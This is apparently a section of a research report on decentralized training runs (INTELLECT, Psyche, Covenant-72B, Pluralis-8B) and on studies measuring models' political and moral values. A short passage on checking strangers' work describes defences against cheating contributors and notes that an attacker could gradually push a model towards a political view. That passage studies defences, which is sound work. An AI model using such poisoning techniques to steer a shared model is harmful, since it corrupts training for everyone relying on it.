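Defenders of fine-tuning can reply that several companies offer base models, and that adapting one costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to train one. Fine-tuning the smallest Hermes 3 model took 147 chip-hours, which would cost about $300 at Ai2's price. A foundation could pay for more than 9,000 runs of that size with the $2.75 million that Ai2 spent on one Olmo 3 run, although people would still have to find the data and do the work. Such models also have an audience. Hugging Face (2026) reports that models from developers with no affiliation to an organisation have risen from 17 to 39 per cent of downloads on the site.

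This is a good argument about the positions an assistant states and the requests it refuses. No nonprofit project is known to have changed a model's politics as much as Nous changed Qwen's refusals, and Rozado produced two opposed assistants from one model. Thousands of small groups with their own views would probably produce a wider range of answers than three or four institutes that all want high scores on the same benchmarks.

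The argument is much weaker for languages and knowledge, which come mainly from pretraining. It also assumes that people will use the choice they have, but more than two-thirds of new derivatives start from one company's models, and most groups fine-tune for a task, not to change the model's values. A community that dislikes Qwen can still switch, as AI Singapore's record shows, but only while other companies keep releasing models worth adapting.

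Public base models could remove that last condition, since anyone can fine-tune Apertus or Olmo as cheaply as a company's model of the same size. So far these models have had trouble competing. In mid-2026, AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* page on Hugging Face showed 296 downloads for the Apertus version and about 1,320 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version. Users could choose either version, but the Qwen model is four times as large, so the download counts are not a fair test of whether people care about public governance.

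## Decentralized training: Prime Intellect and Nous Research's Psyche

Fine-tuners depend on other people's base models because pretraining one normally takes a data centre full of expensive chips. A few startups are trying to remove that obstacle by training models on computers in many places, linked by ordinary internet connections. The best known are Prime Intellect, in San Francisco, and Nous Research, which makes the Hermes models and runs a network called Psyche.

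Prime Intellect and Nous Research have shown that decentralized training works technically, at least at a modest scale, but each company's staff choose what its model learns.

### Why training normally needs one data centre

During pretraining, each chip processes a different batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors. The chips then average their gradients and all make the same update, so their copies of the model stay identical. They do this at every step, many thousands of times.

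A gradient has one number for every parameter, so it is about as big as the model. Chips in a data centre exchange this much data over special cables that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts typical internet links at hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousand times slower.

Waiting for every chip at every step also makes a run fragile. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's training of the largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 chips, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Meta could replace a broken chip and restart from a saved copy, but a network of volunteers has to expect that people will switch off their machines without warning.

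### DiLoCo: communicating less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described the method behind much of this work. They worked at Google DeepMind, so a technique that startups now promote as an alternative to big companies came from one of the biggest. It has two loops:

1. In the inner loop, each worker (a group of chips in one place) takes a copy of the shared model and trains it on its own portion of the text for *H* steps, without contacting the others.
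2. In the outer loop, the workers average their total changes, and an outer optimiser applies the average to the shared model. Every worker then starts again from the new version.

If *p* is a parameter's shared value at the start of a round, and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are its values in the *k* workers' copies after *H* steps, the average change is

*D* = ((*p* − *p*₁) + (*p* − *p*₂) + … + (*p* − *p*ₖ)) / *k*

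Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and three workers finish with 0.44, 0.47 and 0.41. The differences are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.09, so their average, *D*, is 0.06. The simplest outer optimiser would subtract *D* and set the parameter to 0.44. This worked poorly in tests, so DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.

Douillard and colleagues tried the method on a 150-million-parameter model, using eight workers that synchronised every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computing. The final result was about as good even when the workers had quite different kinds of text. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

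Prime Intellect scaled this up to a model with 10 billion parameters. At four bytes per number, an ordinary gradient for that model takes up 40 gigabytes, and the machines would have to send one at every step. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, had workers synchronise once every 100 steps and rounded each change to a single byte. The saving was

(40 GB × 100) / 10 GB = 400

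On the slowest connections in the run, at 500 megabits per second, 40 gigabytes would take nearly 11 minutes to send. A training step took only about 23 seconds, so the chips would have spent most of their time waiting. With the compressed method, machines trained for 38 minutes and then synchronised. Synchronising typically took under two minutes within the United States, which kept the chips busy 96 per cent of the time, and nearly eight minutes across three continents, which kept them busy 83 per cent of the time.

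### DeMo and DisTrO: sending less each time

Nous Research took a different approach, called DeMo, in which machines still communicate at every step but send far less data. Nous's *Democratizing AI* compares DeMo to JPEG, which shrinks a photograph by describing it as a mixture of waves and dropping the ones that matter least.

Most training methods keep a running average of recent gradients, known as momentum. With DeMo, each machine keeps its own momentum, converts it into waves using the same mathematics as JPEG, and sends only the strongest ones. The other machines convert these back into an approximate update. Nous later found that it could send just the sign of each wave, plus or minus, which cut the messages to less than a third of their previous size.

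DisTrO is Nous's name for the family of methods built on DeMo. According to Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, DisTrO cuts the data sent at each step by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Psyche also lets machines start the next step while they are still exchanging results from the last one, so slow connections delay training less.

### Prime Intellect: from 30 contributors to one cluster

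Rowe (2024) reported in *Fortune* that Prime Intellect, when it raised its first $5.5 million, wanted to create a decentralised platform where researchers could build open models together on spare computers. Its three main models have relied less and less on outside computers.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 from scratch in October and November 2024, using Meta's Llama 3 design and a trillion tokens of text. Thirty contributors lent computers, including Hugging Face, the startup Arcee AI and people known only by their online handles. At its peak the run used 14 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, so people with only a gaming PC could not contribute.

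FineWeb-Edu supplied 55 per cent of INTELLECT-1's training text. Most of the rest was code, ordinary FineWeb pages and DCLM. For the last fifth of training, Jaghouar and colleagues raised FineWeb-Edu's share to 80 per cent, because the model already predicted code well and could improve more on prose. INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU, slightly better than Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama but well behind the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on twice as much text.

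Prime Intellect and Arcee then turned INTELLECT-1 into an assistant. They ran 16 rounds of training on example answers and eight on preference data, and merged the most promising versions. Some of the training data came from Microsoft and Ai2. They also trained the model on the next-token probabilities of Meta's largest Llama, which was possible because INTELLECT-1 used Llama's tokenizer. Its MMLU score rose to 49.9. The assistant had therefore learned partly from Meta's assistant, even though its base model was new.

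INTELLECT-2, from May 2025, began with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Only part of the training was distributed (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). Contributors' machines generated answers to mathematics and coding problems, and Prime Intellect's own trusted cluster used those answers to update the model. This division suits reinforcement learning because the contributors' machines don't need to communicate with each other and can use a version of the model that is a few steps old. They did about four and a half times as much computing as the central cluster.

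Prime Intellect chose the 285,000 problems used to train INTELLECT-2. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty for missing a target length. It scored about two points higher than QwQ-32B, the Alibaba model it started from, on a mathematics competition and a coding test, and about two points lower on following instructions. Its answers about immigration or religion probably stayed close to those of QwQ-32B.

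Prime Intellect went back to a data centre for INTELLECT-3. The company started from GLM-4.5-Air, a base model by the Chinese company Z.ai, and did all the training on one cluster of 512 Nvidia chips joined by high-speed cables (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, *INTELLECT-3*, 2025). The model has 106 billion parameters and did very well for its size, scoring 90.8 per cent on a mathematics competition. Many of the example answers used to train it, including those for general chat, came from DeepSeek R1, the model that had already passed Chinese censorship on to a version of Llama.

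Prime Intellect still invites contributions, but now mainly of training environments, which are sets of tasks with rules for scoring the model's attempts. In principle, people can influence a model's values more by writing an environment than by lending a computer. For instance, a group could write one that rewards fair summaries of a religious dispute. For INTELLECT-3, the company chose environments for mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, web research and software repair, and published several of them under its own name.

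Prime Intellect's business has grown quickly. Its *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* announced funding in July 2026 from investors including Nvidia, Intel and Dell, and Axios (2026) put the company's value at $1 billion. Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reports more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue from renting out chips and selling training and deployment tools. By October, The Information's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* called it a "neocloud", a new kind of cloud-computing company.

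### Psyche and the end of Consilience

Psyche coordinates training through a program on the Solana blockchain, a ledger maintained by many computers. The program lists the participants, randomly assigns them text and moves the run from one phase to the next. At first Nous screened the companies and people who supplied computers, and it planned to let anyone join later. An early test run trained a 15-billion-parameter model on chips supplied by Oracle, Lambda and other cloud companies.

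Psyche's first big project was Consilience, a base model with 40 billion parameters. Nous planned to train it from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, with 14 trillion from FineWeb, 4 trillion from FineWeb-2, and the rest mostly computer code. Nous avoided corpora designed to raise benchmark scores because it wanted a model that represented "the entirety of the creative output of humanity". This unusual goal matters for pluralism, but Nous also removed some of the less common languages from FineWeb-2.

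Nous stopped the training run long before the planned 20 trillion tokens. The checkpoint that outside researchers later tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion, or 6 per cent of the plan, and scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says that the run had proved large models could train over the internet, and that the company was now moving "from provability to performance". The weak score probably made that decision easier, although a model so early in its training, on text not chosen for exams, was unlikely to do well on one.

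Nous's next plans were much more conventional. It would run small experiments on Psyche to find the best mix of existing datasets, including FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and a mathematics collection from Nvidia. Nous had avoided this kind of benchmark-friendly data for Consilience. It also used Psyche to post-train the version of Hermes based on ByteDance's model.

Consilience remains the only large base model that Nous has tried to pretrain on Psyche. By late 2026 the company seems to have moved on to other work. Its new funding was for the Hermes agent, and its November release, Arete-27B, is a post-trained Qwen model.

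### Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B

Other networks have since trained models on a larger scale. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that the company Covenant AI and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, trained from scratch on 1.1 trillion tokens. When they published the model in March 2026, its pretraining run was the largest yet carried out over the internet, and anyone with suitable equipment could join.

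Covenant's method combines the two ways of saving bandwidth. Machines synchronise every 30 steps, and from each block of 4,096 changes they send only the 64 largest, keeping the rest for later rounds. Each change needs 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold saving. Combined with the 30-step interval, this means machines transmit about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training.

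Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text, but it dates from 2023. Almost all of Covenant's training text came from DCLM.

Lidin and colleagues call this "fully democratized" participation, meaning that contributors didn't need permission. Each did need at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which could be rented but cost far more to buy than most individuals can afford. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, and about 17 contributed to a typical update.

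Pluralis Research asked much less of its contributors. In July 2026 Avraham and colleagues reported that 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, had trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days. Pluralis divided the model's layers into seven stages, and each machine held only one, so nobody needed enough memory for the whole model. Text passed through a chain of machines, one for each stage. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network was 63 per cent as efficient as a data centre, and the model learned almost as well as one trained in the usual way.

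Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, all from FineWeb-Edu. Covenant's run used about 18 times as much computing, estimated roughly by multiplying parameters by tokens. So the network that ordinary people could join produced a much smaller model than the one that required data-centre hardware.

### Checking strangers' work

If anyone can join a training run and earn rewards, some people will try to get paid for work they haven't done, and others may want to damage the model. Prime Intellect and Psyche each have their own way of catching them.

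For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used a system called TOPLOC to check that contributors ran the right model. As a contributor's machine writes an answer, it records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity every 32 tokens. A trusted computer then runs the finished answer through the model and compares fingerprints, which won't match if the contributor secretly used a smaller model. Checking an answer can be up to 100 times faster than writing it, because the trusted computer processes all the tokens at once instead of one after another.

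Contributors could also cheat by answering only easy problems. To prevent this, the system uses a machine's network address, the training step and the number of answers the machine has already submitted to calculate which problems it must answer. The system penalizes machines that fail the checks and removes them from the network.

In Covenant's system, Gauntlet, a validator measures the model's error before and after applying a contributor's update, using small samples of the text that the contributor had to train on and of other text. If the update helps more with the other text, it receives a negative score, because the contributor may have copied someone else's work. Gauntlet also limits how much any one contributor can change the model.

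Verifying work was a harder problem for Nous with Psyche. The network can give two machines the same text and compare their results, but rounding and compression make even results from honest participants differ slightly. A check that is too strict will reject honest work, while one that is too lenient could let an attacker gradually push the model in some direction, perhaps towards a political view. Nous called practical verification "still an open problem" and had not yet measured how much influence such an attacker could gain.

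These checks also prevent contributors from influencing the model for legitimate reasons. Suppose a Catholic university joined Covenant's run and trained its share of the model on papal encyclicals instead of the web pages it had received. Gauntlet would probably score its changes poorly and leave them out. The rule is sensible because software can't distinguish a principled contributor from a saboteur, but it means that who contributes matters less as a network's checks improve.

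### Who decides what the model learns

*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of these methods, classifies INTELLECT-1 as "community-driven" decentralisation, a label that describes where the computers came from. In their accounts of INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues describe no vote by contributors on the training text, the example answers or the release. For INTELLECT-2, a public ledger recorded who owned the run and what each machine contributed. The run's operator created the tasks that contributors' machines carried out.

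Contributors affected how long training could last. Jaghouar and colleagues chose a training schedule for INTELLECT-1 that they could lengthen or shorten depending on how many computers people offered. Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen their schedule when fewer people joined Covenant's run than expected. In both cases, the researchers still chose the training data.

Nous writes that Psyche coordinates runs with "no human intermediary", and once a run starts, software does assign the text and choose which machines check the others. But Nous's staff picked Consilience's corpus and design, removed the rarer languages and decided when to stop. Nous's descriptions of the network don't mention contributors having a vote on these decisions.

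Bittensor, the blockchain network that rewarded Covenant's contributors, lets holders of a digital token invest it in particular projects, which affects how the network divides newly issued tokens among those projects. Holders can thus help decide which training projects get money, in proportion to their wealth. They don't vote on whether a model should train on DCLM or how it should answer a question about abortion. Covenant AI carried out the post-training separately, after the distributed run.

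Pluralis makes the most ambitious claim about ownership. Since each machine holds only one stage, Avraham and colleagues argue that contributors could own a model collectively and share the income from it. They also propose a way to stop anyone from extracting the complete parameters. But a share of the revenue would not by itself give contributors a vote, and Pluralis chose the corpus for this run. A single component, the Authorizer, admits machines and assigns them to stages, and Pluralis also hosted the services that saved copies of the model.

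If nobody could download the parameters of a collectively owned model, as people can with Apertus or Olmo, a dissatisfied minority of its owners could not leave with a copy and retrain it. This would be a serious drawback for pluralism.

Contributors could gain more influence if networks offered them a choice of training runs. Psyche can coordinate several at once, and its early design let machines join any of them. If one run used FineWeb-Edu and another used a corpus that religious groups or trade unions had assembled, chip owners could support the one they preferred. Even then, a cloud company with 10,000 chips would have far more influence than a person with one.

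Investors influence Prime Intellect and Nous in a more conventional way. Both companies are venture-funded, so they need to earn money from customers, who mostly want capable models and cheap computing. That may be why both moved from pretraining new models on pooled computers, which had produced mediocre ones, to post-training strong models from China.

### Freedom from one company's idea of alignment

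In *Democratizing AI*, Nous argues that when only large corporations can afford to train models, those models will almost certainly follow "a closed entity's vision for 'alignment'". Psyche, it says, can create models that no single entity controls. The models' starting points and training data are a good test of how far the networks have escaped other companies' choices:

| Model | Started from | Company models that helped write, choose or sort its training data |
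|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Scratch | Meta's Llama, which scored pages for FineWeb-Edu and guided post-training; OpenAI's GPT-4, through DCLM's filter |
| INTELLECT-2 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B | A DeepSeek model based on Qwen, which helped sort problems by difficulty |
| INTELLECT-3 | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air base model | DeepSeek R1, which wrote example answers; Qwen3, which helped sort problems by difficulty |
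| Consilience | Scratch | No chatbot scored pages for FineWeb |
| Covenant-72B | Scratch | GPT-4, through DCLM's filter |
| Pluralis-8B | Scratch | Llama, through FineWeb-Edu |

Consilience has the best claim to independence, but Nous abandoned it after 6 per cent of the planned training. The other models built from scratch don't depend on any company's base model, but they were trained on much the same filtered web pages as models from Ai2 and Hugging Face. Training on the same data with different computers is very unlikely to change a model's politics.

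Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) warns that the leading labs "share a remarkably similar worldview", and that agents built on their models could all fail in the same way. In response, Nous post-trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B "to reinforce Western values" rather than pretraining a new model. It published the training data and an 803-prompt test covering seven categories of values, so outsiders can examine what it means by Western. This adds to pluralism between models because people can now choose between Qwen and a version with different aims, although the new values are again those of one company.

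Distributed training is more convincing as insurance. If Alibaba and Meta stopped releasing base models, or a government restricted access to large clusters, groups could still train models by combining the chips they had. Prime Intellect, Nous and Pluralis have all published their software, so a group could train on its own corpus without their approval. Running its own versions of services such as Pluralis's Authorizer would also free it from the single points of control in the existing networks.

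Some institutions could afford a decentralized training run. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 chips for 42 days, or about 113,000 chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3, that would cost no more than $226,000, excluding staff and earlier experiments. However, the money would buy a fairly weak base model. A group that has to rent chips also might as well rent them all in one place, as Prime Intellect's return to a single cluster suggests.

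Pooling makes more sense for groups that already own scattered computers, such as universities in several countries. They could agree on a corpus and a charter first, as BigScience did, and then train without waiting for time on a national supercomputer. None of the networks described here has yet done a large training run for such a group.

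## Measured political, moral and cultural values of these models

The builders described so far made some decisions that companies did not, and a few of those decisions changed which languages a model can use or what it refuses to do. It is harder to establish whether they also changed the model's values. If Olmo answers a question about immigration differently from GPT, that proves little, because Claude, another company's model, may differ from GPT just as much.

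A fair test would check whether noncommercial models differ from company models by more than models differ within each group. If *D* is the average distance between two models' answers, the effect of governance is

*G* = *D*(mixed pairs) − (*D*(company pairs) + *D*(noncommercial pairs)) / 2

Suppose mixed pairs are 10 points apart on a political scale, company pairs 9 points and noncommercial pairs 7. Then *G* is 10 − 8 = 2, and a user could infer very little about a model's politics from who governs it. If mixed pairs were 20 points apart, *G* would be 12, and governance, or something that goes with it, would make a large difference to a model's politics.

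To rule out other causes of a difference in values, the community-governed and nonprofit models have to match the company models in size, language and post-training. Pythia is a base model from 2023 with at most 12 billion parameters, so comparing it with a company's newest assistant would mostly measure the effects of age, size and post-training. None of the studies below makes the full comparison, but several make part of it.

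### Why questionnaires mislead

Researchers usually measure values with a questionnaire. They show the model a statement, tell it to choose one of a few fixed answers, score the answers and compare the scores with those of politicians or the public. This takes few resources and lets them put the same questions to dozens of models.

In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues gave models the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. The models' answers changed when the researchers reworded the statements, and changed again when they let the models reply freely. The researchers suggested that the compass was a "spinning arrow", meaning that the test might not reveal stable political views. People also rarely ask chatbots to take such quizzes. They are more likely to ask for help with a speech, or for an explanation of why their neighbours disagree with them.

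Refusals also make a model's values hard to measure. If a researcher records a refusal as the midpoint of the scale, a model that won't discuss abortion appears centrist. Base models are even harder to assess because they often give no valid answer.

Comparing models with one another is more reliable than placing a single model on a scale. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites an audit in which the choice of model explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in political scores, while wording explained less than 2 per cent. This is encouraging for a test like *G*, which depends only on distances between models.

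### The same lean in three separate corpora

Ceron and colleagues dealt with the wording problem by asking each question many times. They used 239 statements from seven European countries' voting advice websites, which match voters with parties. Each statement had six versions, including a negation and one with the opposite meaning, and they paired each version with 12 instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement.

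They then calculated a model's stance on each of eight policy issues:

stance = (*a*₁*r*₁ + *a*₂*r*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*r*ₙ) / *n*

*a* is 1 if agreeing with a statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. The model's response, *r*, runs from −1 for consistent disagreement to 1 for consistent agreement. The table gives an example for a larger welfare state. The childcare statement comes from the real list, but the other two statements and all the responses are invented.

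| Statement | *a* | *r* | *a* × *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare should be free for at least three days a week | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The government should cut unemployment benefits | −1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| The state pension should rise | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The products add up to 1.2, and dividing by three gives a stance of 0.4, or moderate support. A stance near zero is ambiguous because the model's answers may waver on every statement, or they may firmly support some parts of a policy and firmly oppose others.

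An OpenAI model labelled documents in the training text as supporting, opposing or neutral. A corpus's stance is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the total of the two. In the sample from the Pile, 1,061 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 313 opposed it, a stance of 0.54. On restricting immigration, 459 were in favour and 533 against, a stance of only −0.07.

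Ceron and colleagues also had two models, from Alibaba and Google, sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral:

| Training text | Model | Documents with a clear lean | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia | 6.2% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 4.5% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3, for pretraining | Olmo 3 | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Mid-training mix | Olmo 3 | 4.9% | 1.66 |
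| Example answers | Olmo 3 | 2.6% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3 | 2.3% | 4.46 |

These ratios depend on what counts as left and right. The sorting models' instructions used American party vocabulary, such as "death tax" for the right and "estate tax" for the left, but the test statements came from Europe. On expert-labelled news articles, the sorting models identified 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

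To check their results without a classifier, Ceron and colleagues counted politically slanted documents from well-known American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 per cent of them in the three corpora that record web addresses. However, 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79 per cent) were left-leaning. The corpora seem to reproduce the balance of the most popular American news sites fairly closely, so the slant could have arisen without anyone at Ai2 or in Abu Dhabi favouring one side.

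The stances of the four pretraining and mid-training corpora correlated at 0.96 on average across the eight issues. The Pile and RefinedWeb correlated at 0.997, although Discord volunteers assembled the Pile from 22 components and a state-backed institute filtered RefinedWeb from web pages. Builders' choices changed the strength of some stances. For instance, these two corpora differed significantly from Olmo's on free-market economics and open foreign policy, but all four leaned the same way.

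The models' answers mostly followed their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with its corpus. This figure is hard to interpret because five of the pairings are stages of Olmo 3 and the corpora are so similar. Olmo's answers would probably correlate almost as well with Falcon's corpus as with its own, so the result is weak evidence that Ai2's particular choices gave Olmo its politics.

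Pythia is a partial exception. Its correlation with the Pile was 0.66, but this was not significant (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.93). It was the only model that leaned towards restricting immigration, though only slightly. It also gave many invalid answers, which are a likelier explanation for these differences than independent thinking by EleutherAI's volunteers.

Olmo's base model already leaned the same way as the post-trained model on each issue. The post-training data contained less political content than the pretraining data but leaned further left, and its example answers took a significantly stronger stance on five of the eight issues.

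The study is correlational and covers only English. It includes no model from an ordinary company, so it can supply only one term of *G*, the distance between noncommercial models, which looks small on these issues.

### A Swiss questionnaire and 48 real votes

Barmettler compared many more models, nearly all evidently commercial. The questions came from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice site, and 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, had also answered them. Of the 72 models, 66 answered enough questions to be included.

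All 66 models fell in a narrow band to the left of parliament's centre. Neither the developer's country nor the model's openness made a detectable difference. On Barmettler's agreement scale, pairs of leading models scored 92.3 on average, compared with 88.6 for pairs of politicians from the same party. The scale is lenient. Answers of "rather yes" and "rather no" to the same question still score 75 out of 100, so models that hedge will look alike even when they disagree.

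Barmettler gave nine companies' flagship models the official information on 48 federal referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and told them to answer yes or no. Google's Gemini refused to answer nearly all the short German versions, which left eight models for the main analysis.

The models had generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens on the Smartvote questionnaire, but this leftward pattern disappeared on the referendums, where most agreed more with the Centre party and the Liberals, which are further right. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict its position on the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

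This may be partly because left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will seem to move right even if it has no right-wing views. xAI's Grok accepted only three of the 48 proposals, and Mistral's model accepted eight. Both models rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

The language of the question also affected some models' answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 per cent of the votes, but Mistral's model did so on only half. Mistral's model answered yes on 17 per cent of proposals in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, though it refused to answer many of the questions in Romansh. Researchers who compare Olmo's answers in English with Apertus's answers in German could therefore mistake an effect of language for an effect of governance.

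Barmettler tested no noncommercial model on the referendums. The 66 models in the questionnaire came from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel, so Apertus, which is Swiss, was not included. The paper does not name all the models, so it is unclear whether Olmo was among them. The paper's comparison of 26 open models with 40 closed ones does not isolate noncommercial models, because companies such as Meta and DeepSeek also make open models. Apertus would be an obvious model to test on the same referendums, given its Swiss charter and its training in Romansh.

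### Moral and cultural judgements

Political questions leave out much of what people mean by values. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used a theory associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, which explains moral judgements by six foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. American liberals tend to put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weight the foundations more evenly.

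Kirgis gave 21 models 116 short scenes from an earlier survey of Americans and had them rate each from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). In a scene about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year, and in one about fairness, a student copies a classmate's answers in an exam.

On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the American public did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially with OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly.

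All 21 models in the study came from six companies, so it has no results for noncommercial models. Models from the same company tended to cluster together, and those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the public than recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The study is still useful for testing whether governance affects a model's values, because any such effect would have to stand out against these differences between companies.

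The study also found that within most companies, larger and more capable models were further from the public's judgements, so comparisons between models need to match them by size. If the 8-billion-parameter Apertus turned out to be closer to public opinion than Claude, the reason could be its small size rather than its charter. The evidence is preliminary because the study used fixed answers, one human survey and usually ten responses per question.

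Rewording the prompt reversed BLOOMZ's match with international opinion surveys on cultural values. That effect would exceed most plausible differences between models from different builders, so any comparison of Aya, Olmo or Apertus with company models would need many prompt wordings, and preferably several languages, to be informative.

### How alike the answers are

Another approach is to compare what models write instead of giving them a questionnaire. *Artificial Hivemind* compared models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, including answers from several Ai2 models and Cohere's Aya Expanse. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that roughly represents what the text is about. The more closely two embeddings point in the same direction, the higher their similarity, up to 100.

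The full results make it possible to compare models of roughly similar size. These are their average similarities to the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

| Model | Builder | Similarity to Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 78.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Ai2, from Meta's base model | 77.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Ai2 | 76.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Cohere's research lab | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 74.5 |
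| Mistral Nemo | Mistral and Nvidia | 74.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 71.9 |

Qwen's repeated answers had a similarity of 83.7 to one another. Ai2's models are near the top of the table, and OLMo 2 is closer to Qwen than Google's or Meta's model is. If nonprofit governance produced distinctive answers, Ai2's models should be near the bottom.

Tülu 3 is the most interesting case because it started from the same base model as Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant. After Ai2's post-training, Tülu 3 was more similar to Qwen than Meta's assistant was. The difference is under three points and might come from length or formatting, but it is no evidence that a nonprofit's post-training moves a model away from the mainstream.

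Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same request typically have a similarity of 70 to 72 even when they express different ideas. Most of the scores in the table are only a few points higher, so they are limited evidence that the answers share ideas. However, answers in the original study passed a threshold of 80 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some real likeness remains. The 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues used all came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

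Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, come closer to the form of the test set out above, because they compare distances between models with distances within one model. They tested 18 models, three of them from the OLMo family, on 279 requests, and measured 25 features of each answer. For each feature they calculated

*N* = (*D*(random) − *D*(between)) / (*D*(random) − *D*(within))

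*D*(between) is the average distance between two models' answers to a request, *D*(within) is the distance between one model's answers to the same request, and *D*(random) is the distance between answers picked at random from the whole collection. *N* is 1 when two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 when their answers are as far apart as random ones.

For embeddings, the three distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so *N* was 0.719 / 0.794, or about 0.91. For the way an answer opens, *N* was only 0.115. The models covered similar content, but each had its own vocabulary, formatting, greetings and sign-offs.

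Between 2024 and 2026, embeddings of answers from different models in five families, including OLMo, became 10 per cent closer. But when Qiu and colleagues matched the answers sentence by sentence, they found that the answers had become 9.6 per cent further apart. The sentence-level measure agreed better with human readers' judgements of meaning, so the popular belief that models are steadily becoming more alike rests partly on a coarse measure of similarity.

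These averages pool every pair of models, so they do not isolate the results for Ai2's models. A distinctive sign-off also does not show that a model has distinctive moral values, since two assistants may open their answers on assisted dying quite differently and then offer the same advice.

### When the likeness appears

Builders who want different values need to know which stage of training to change. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo's political direction was already present in its base model. Barmettler cites other work in which base models started near the centre and post-training moved them left. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because base models answer so inconsistently that a real lean can average out to near neutral.

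In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for the origin of repetitive answers rather than political ones. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from Ai2's Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training. Each model's answers were already very similar after training on example answers, and training with preference pairs and reinforcement learning made them only modestly more similar.

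To test whether the example answers had caused the preference for certain metaphors, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base model on 950 examples from LIMA, an existing collection of instructions and answers, and 30 examples of how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 used any of the five topics tested later. The model still favoured certain metaphors, such as time as a river, so those preferences must have come from pretraining.

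They then tried to teach the model a new metaphor for time. Adding one example that called time a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model still called time a river in 48 per cent of its answers. Adding one example of a metaphor it already tended to use made that metaphor much more common. Repeating the sandwich example five to seven times did teach it the new metaphor.

The same might be true of values. A few examples could strengthen a position to which the base model already assigns a high probability, while an unfamiliar position would need much more repetition. But findings about metaphors may not apply to moral convictions, and about 1,000 examples are far fewer than the millions in Olmo's post-training. Bhatia and colleagues did change models' stances with example answers, and Rozado did so with several million tokens of political writing.

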